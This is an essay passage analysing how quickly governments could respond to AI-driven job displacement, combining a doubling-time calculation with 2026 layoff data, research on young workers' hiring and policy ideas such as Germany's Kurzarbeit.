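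The alternatives to automation also disappear. Once every phone company has automated its calls, the outside firms that used to supply human agents go out of business. Meanwhile, customers get used to a service that answers at three in the morning, and staff at small offices that let AI do the accounts forget how to do them.

Investors also come to depend on automation. 赵, in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！*, describes a Goldman Sachs calculation of what would justify current spending on AI. Users would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications for suppliers to earn the profits that share prices seem to be based on. Much of that money would probably have to come from savings on wages. A government that limited automation would therefore reduce the value of many voters' pensions.

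For all these reasons, bringing back human agents costs more than keeping them. Suppose reopening the call centre would cost $100 million (an invented figure) for premises, training and software, spread over five years. Going back to human agents would then cost $80 million a year instead of $60 million. Losing 300,000 customers would have been enough to stop the company from closing the centre, but it would have to lose 400,000 to make reopening worthwhile.

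### Dependence and public support

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines whether governments that wanted to restrain the development of advanced AI would still be able to. It lists 15 ways governments could lose this ability and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

One of them is society's dependence on AI, together with public support for it, which Barnett rates "difficult" to reverse. As businesses, armies and households build AI into what they do, the immediate downsides of restraint become more obvious. People may also like AI because it helps cure diseases or keeps them company, though Barnett adds that job losses could turn some of them against it. Barnett rates the political influence of AI companies "reversible".

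The paper covers developing new AI systems, not using existing ones at work. Barnett would ideally let people keep using today's AI, partly because restraint would then require them to give up less and would be more popular. A government could therefore follow all of Barnett's advice while a phone company kept using AI to answer calls.

Barnett's argument about timing is more relevant to jobs. It is that governments should act early because there may be no clear sign that a point of no return is near. This is probably too pessimistic for workplaces, because a company can hire people again if someone pays for it, whereas nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy of a dangerous AI model.

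### How much time would there be?

The response lag is the time between the public's first strong reaction to a harm and a measure that reduces it. A simple calculation, meant as an illustration and not a forecast, shows how short the lag would have to be for the response to come before the harm is severe.

Count workers as displaced if they have lost a job to automation and not found a comparable one. Suppose their share of the workforce doubles every d years, the public reacts strongly when it reaches A, and the harm becomes severe at B. Getting from A to B takes log₂(B/A) doublings, so the response comes in time only if

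response lag < d × log₂(B/A).

If people react when 2% of workers are displaced, the harm is severe at 10%, and displacement doubles every two years, the time limit for the response is 2 × log₂(5), or about 4.6 years. The 10% level is a proxy for a severe slide, which also involves a labour share below 40% and a loss of power. The table shows how the time limit changes.

| Displacement doubles every | Reaction at 1% | Reaction at 2% | Reaction at 5% |
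|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 years | 2.3 years | 1.0 year |
| 2 years | 6.6 years | 4.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 4 years | 13.3 years | 9.3 years | 4.0 years |

If people react when displacement is half as high, they gain only the time it takes displacement to double once. But if displacement doubles twice as fast, they have half as much time. To have 4.6 years when displacement doubles every year, people would have to react when only one worker in 250 had been displaced.

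Some responses have been fast enough for most of these cases. British supermarkets dropped genetically modified ingredients in under two years, and data centres went from dividing opinion evenly to 40 defeats in 41 votes in a little over a year. Legislation is often slower. The European Union's AI Act took over three years to pass, according to the think tank CFG's *The closing window for AI governance*, and Britain's mill workers waited decades for effective laws. If displacement doubled every year, a law as slow as the AI Act would come too late unless people reacted when displacement was around 1%, and even then the law would have almost no time to work.

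Passing a law ends the lag only if the law reduces the harm. California's disclosure rule for layoffs, for example, would not save any jobs at the phone company.

### Where steady growth misleads

Automation has tended to eliminate jobs in sudden steps. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, describes research by the Goldman economist Joseph Briggs on routine jobs, such as clerk and machine operator. These jobs' share of US employment held steady while the economy grew but dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. One explanation is that companies use recessions to reorganise and lay off their less productive staff.

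*A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (AI Frontiers, 2026) cites research finding that up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. Briggs estimates that AI could eventually displace up to 9% of workers. If 90% of those losses came in a single year, displacement could rise from under 1% to 9%, and a government that expected to have 4.6 years to respond would have only one.

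That is close to a worst case, and Briggs's own figures suggest a smaller effect. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose.

Growth also has to slow eventually, as AI runs out of jobs it can do cheaply. Briggs's 9% would never reach the 10% line, although slower hiring could reduce employment by a further 3%. The estimate assumes that AI raises productivity by 15%, and economists disagree widely about that. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu's projection of a 0.71% productivity gain over ten years with scenarios by Anton Korinek in which the economy grows by up to 18% a year. Goldman's ratio is about 0.6% of workers displaced for each 1% gain in productivity, so Acemoglu's figure implies that only about 0.4%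 would be displaced, and the slide would stop without any pushback.

Even the occupations that technology hit hardest took years to shrink. 赵 reports that the 25 occupations in Goldman's sample, including typists, travel agents and telephone operators, lost an average of a quarter of their jobs in five years. Photo processors lost nearly 60%. Goldman chose these occupations because technology had affected them so badly. If AI resembles earlier technologies, most jobs should therefore disappear more slowly.

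### How many people has AI displaced so far?

By the end of October, US employers had blamed AI for 121,401 job cuts, about 20% of all cuts announced in 2026. The share reached 21% by the end of November, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The monthly numbers were uneven, going from a record 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which compiles these figures, counted 692,510 announced job cuts for all reasons through November, 41% fewer than a year earlier (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). But the companies blaming AI for cuts are no longer mainly technology firms. Andy Challenger of the firm says consumer-goods makers and insurers now tie AI to their long-term plans (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce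 by 20 to 30% by 2030.

Announced cuts miss a lot of displacement because they leave out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, which is how Klarna has reduced its staff (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). When the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon surveyed 1,250 Americans in the summer of 2026, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, a much higher figure than announced cuts suggest (SmarterArticles, *AI and the Jobs Never Posted*, 2026).

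The survey's 3% is nearly five million people in a workforce of about 160 million. Employers have blamed AI for 214,218 job cuts since 2023, or 0.13% of the workforce. The survey figure is about 22 times the layoff figure, a difference of four and a half doublings. If the public's strong reaction began in 2026 and displacement doubles every two years, there are three and a half years left before the harm is severe according to the survey figure, and more than 12 according to the layoff count.

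The survey probably overstates displacement, since some respondents may wrongly blame AI and many have presumably found new work. Its margin of error is about one percentage point. The true figure is probably between the two, but that range is too wide to tell whether a law passed in 2030 would come in time.

### The layoff wave that has not arrived

Goldman's economists wrote in November that the layoff rate had stayed historically low in 2026, despite fears at the start of the year of an AI-driven wave of layoffs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that new claims for unemployment benefits were averaging 195,000 a week, the lowest on record. Goldman expects another year of little hiring and little firing before AI has a larger effect. It considers a recession the most likely trigger for AI-driven layoffs but does not forecast one in 2027.

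The US job market shows some signs of weakness. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). But unemployment fell to 4%, and one month of job losses is not enough to show a recession.

Data-centre construction may be masking some of the job losses from AI. Goldman estimated in June that AI was reducing employment by about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects. But Lichtenberg reports that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than its normal trend since 2022 would suggest. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished. They would also disappear if investment in AI collapsed, and other firms could decide to automate during the resulting slump.

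### Young people who never got hired

The clearest signs of displacement are among people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied payroll records of millions of US workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. But in occupations exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed work. Experienced workers showed no such gap.

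The gap had been about 15% in July 2025, according to Huxiu. At that rate of growth it would double in about 2.7 years, somewhat slower than in the example, though two measurements are too few to tell whether growth is exponential. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI.

Other research has found less. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. Both results could be true, because a graduate who wanted to write software but works in a shop is not unemployed. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen most in exposed occupations. But fewer people were leaving their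 jobs too, and firms that used AI heavily did not differ significantly from others in total employment.

Most of the US gap comes from reduced hiring, which is hard to protest. A graduate whose applications get no reply has no employer to strike against and cannot tell whether the cause was AI or a weak economy. The public may therefore react later than it would to the same number of layoffs. Young adults have become much more pessimistic about AI and jobs, though, so many of them may blame AI anyway.

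Layoffs may become more important later, and older workers would then suffer more. According to 赵, people leaving or losing their jobs mattered more than reduced hiring in Goldman's 25 occupations. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that displaced workers take about five weeks longer to find a new job and that those aged 35 and over fare worst.

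### Can we believe firms that blame AI?

By blaming layoffs on AI instead of weak sales, a chief executive can sound modern and avoid sounding unsuccessful. Kate Fortmueller, who researches film and television labour at Georgia State University, told Cameron that AI often seems to be a "convenient boogey-man" for cuts that executives want anyway. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, adds that there is still little evidence that AI has made workplaces more productive. One workplace analytics company found that people who used AI worked 90 minutes longer a day.

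AI can also lead to layoffs without doing the work of the people laid off. Andy Challenger has said that even where AI is not replacing particular jobs, the money for those jobs is going to AI. A company that lays off 100 people to pay for computing power has cut jobs because of AI, whether or not AI can do their work.

Exaggerated claims about AI layoffs could help the optimist's case, because people would react before much displacement had occurred. But if the layoffs then turned out to have other causes, voters might ignore the next warning. Later AI layoffs could also be underreported, because firms have reason to stop mentioning AI once it brings them bad publicity or legal obligations, and New York's layoff form has shown how easily they can leave it out.

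### Runaway displacement or enough friction

Cameron reports that Dabla-Norris and Korinek contrast two scenarios. In one, public scepticism and regulation create friction, and the effects are manageable. In the other, a "runaway scenario", AI displaces workers on a wide scale.

In the calculation's runaway scenario, displacement doubles quickly. In the friction scenario, scepticism and rules lengthen the doubling time or stop the growth before it reaches the severe level. But this scenario assumes much of what the optimist has to prove, which is that scepticism and rules will be strong enough and come early enough. It shows that a good outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

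The job market of 2026 looks more like the friction scenario, but AI Frontiers argues that AI may first resemble earlier waves of automation and later displace people on a much larger scale. If so, a few years of low displacement would be weak evidence about which future was coming. A better test would be whether displacement stayed low through the next recession.

Planning exercises give some idea of how people might respond. Partnership on AI's *Planning for more than one future* reports that many participants doubted that the remedies they discussed would be enough in a "Fast" scenario. In its global discussions, participants objected most strongly to pausing AI agents already in use, preferring to deal with the risks before deployment. That preference is sensible, but it also shows how reluctant people may be to withdraw a system once it is running.

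### Does slow adoption buy time?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology" that will spread through the economy gradually. Adoption figures give this view some support. Lichtenberg reports that about 25% of US workplaces used AI in late 2026, and another 28% expected to start within six months. Narayanan thinks that as AI takes over the core tasks of a job, people will spend more time checking and supervising.

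The political writer Richard Hanania adds that managers want to keep staff for reasons that have little to do with output. They like having people to boss around, want someone to share the blame when things go wrong, and would feel bad about cutting jobs. Hanania thinks such "sticky norms" limit how efficient the economy can become, according to Lichtenberg.

If this slowed the doubling of displacement from two years to four, the limit in the example would rise from 4.6 to 9.3 years, enough time for at least two US presidential elections and a law as slow as the AI Act. This is probably the best argument that a response would come in time.

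But lock-in can be fast even when job losses are slow. The phone company could keep all 2,000 agents but move its records, training and billing onto AI, leaving them unable to do their jobs without it. Slow losses also cause less alarm, so people may not use the extra time to push back.

Slow adoption could also lead to a sudden change later. Suppose the AI can do the agents' work in 2027, but the company keeps them because their manager likes them and profits are good. Then a recession comes in 2031, and the company dismisses them all in a month. Employment statistics would have shown no problem for four years. If many firms behaved this way, the number of jobs they could cut at short notice would grow each year as AI improved.

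### Preparing a response in advance

A government can shorten the response lag by passing a measure before anyone needs it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, Germany already had Kurzarbeit, a scheme that replaces part of workers' lost pay when firms cut hours instead of jobs. AI Frontiers says it helped Germany become the only G7 country to avoid rising unemployment. The scheme suits a temporary slump better than permanent automation, since the phone company would have no reason to keep agents on short hours if it never expected to need them again.

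A law on automation could instead start wage support or a tax automatically once displacement passed 2%. Legislators would not need to know in advance whether the harm would come, so this partly answers Collingridge's dilemma. But they would have to agree on how to measure displacement, and a later government could repeal the law before displacement reached the threshold.

Governments cannot wait for a trigger before starting some remedies. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson want governments to start experimenting now with giving everyone a share of capital, because spreading ownership widely would take several decades, according to AI Frontiers.

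Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct later. By that standard, the right to reach a person has value beyond the 200 jobs it would save at the phone company, because those agents would still know how to do the work and could train others if the country changed its mind.
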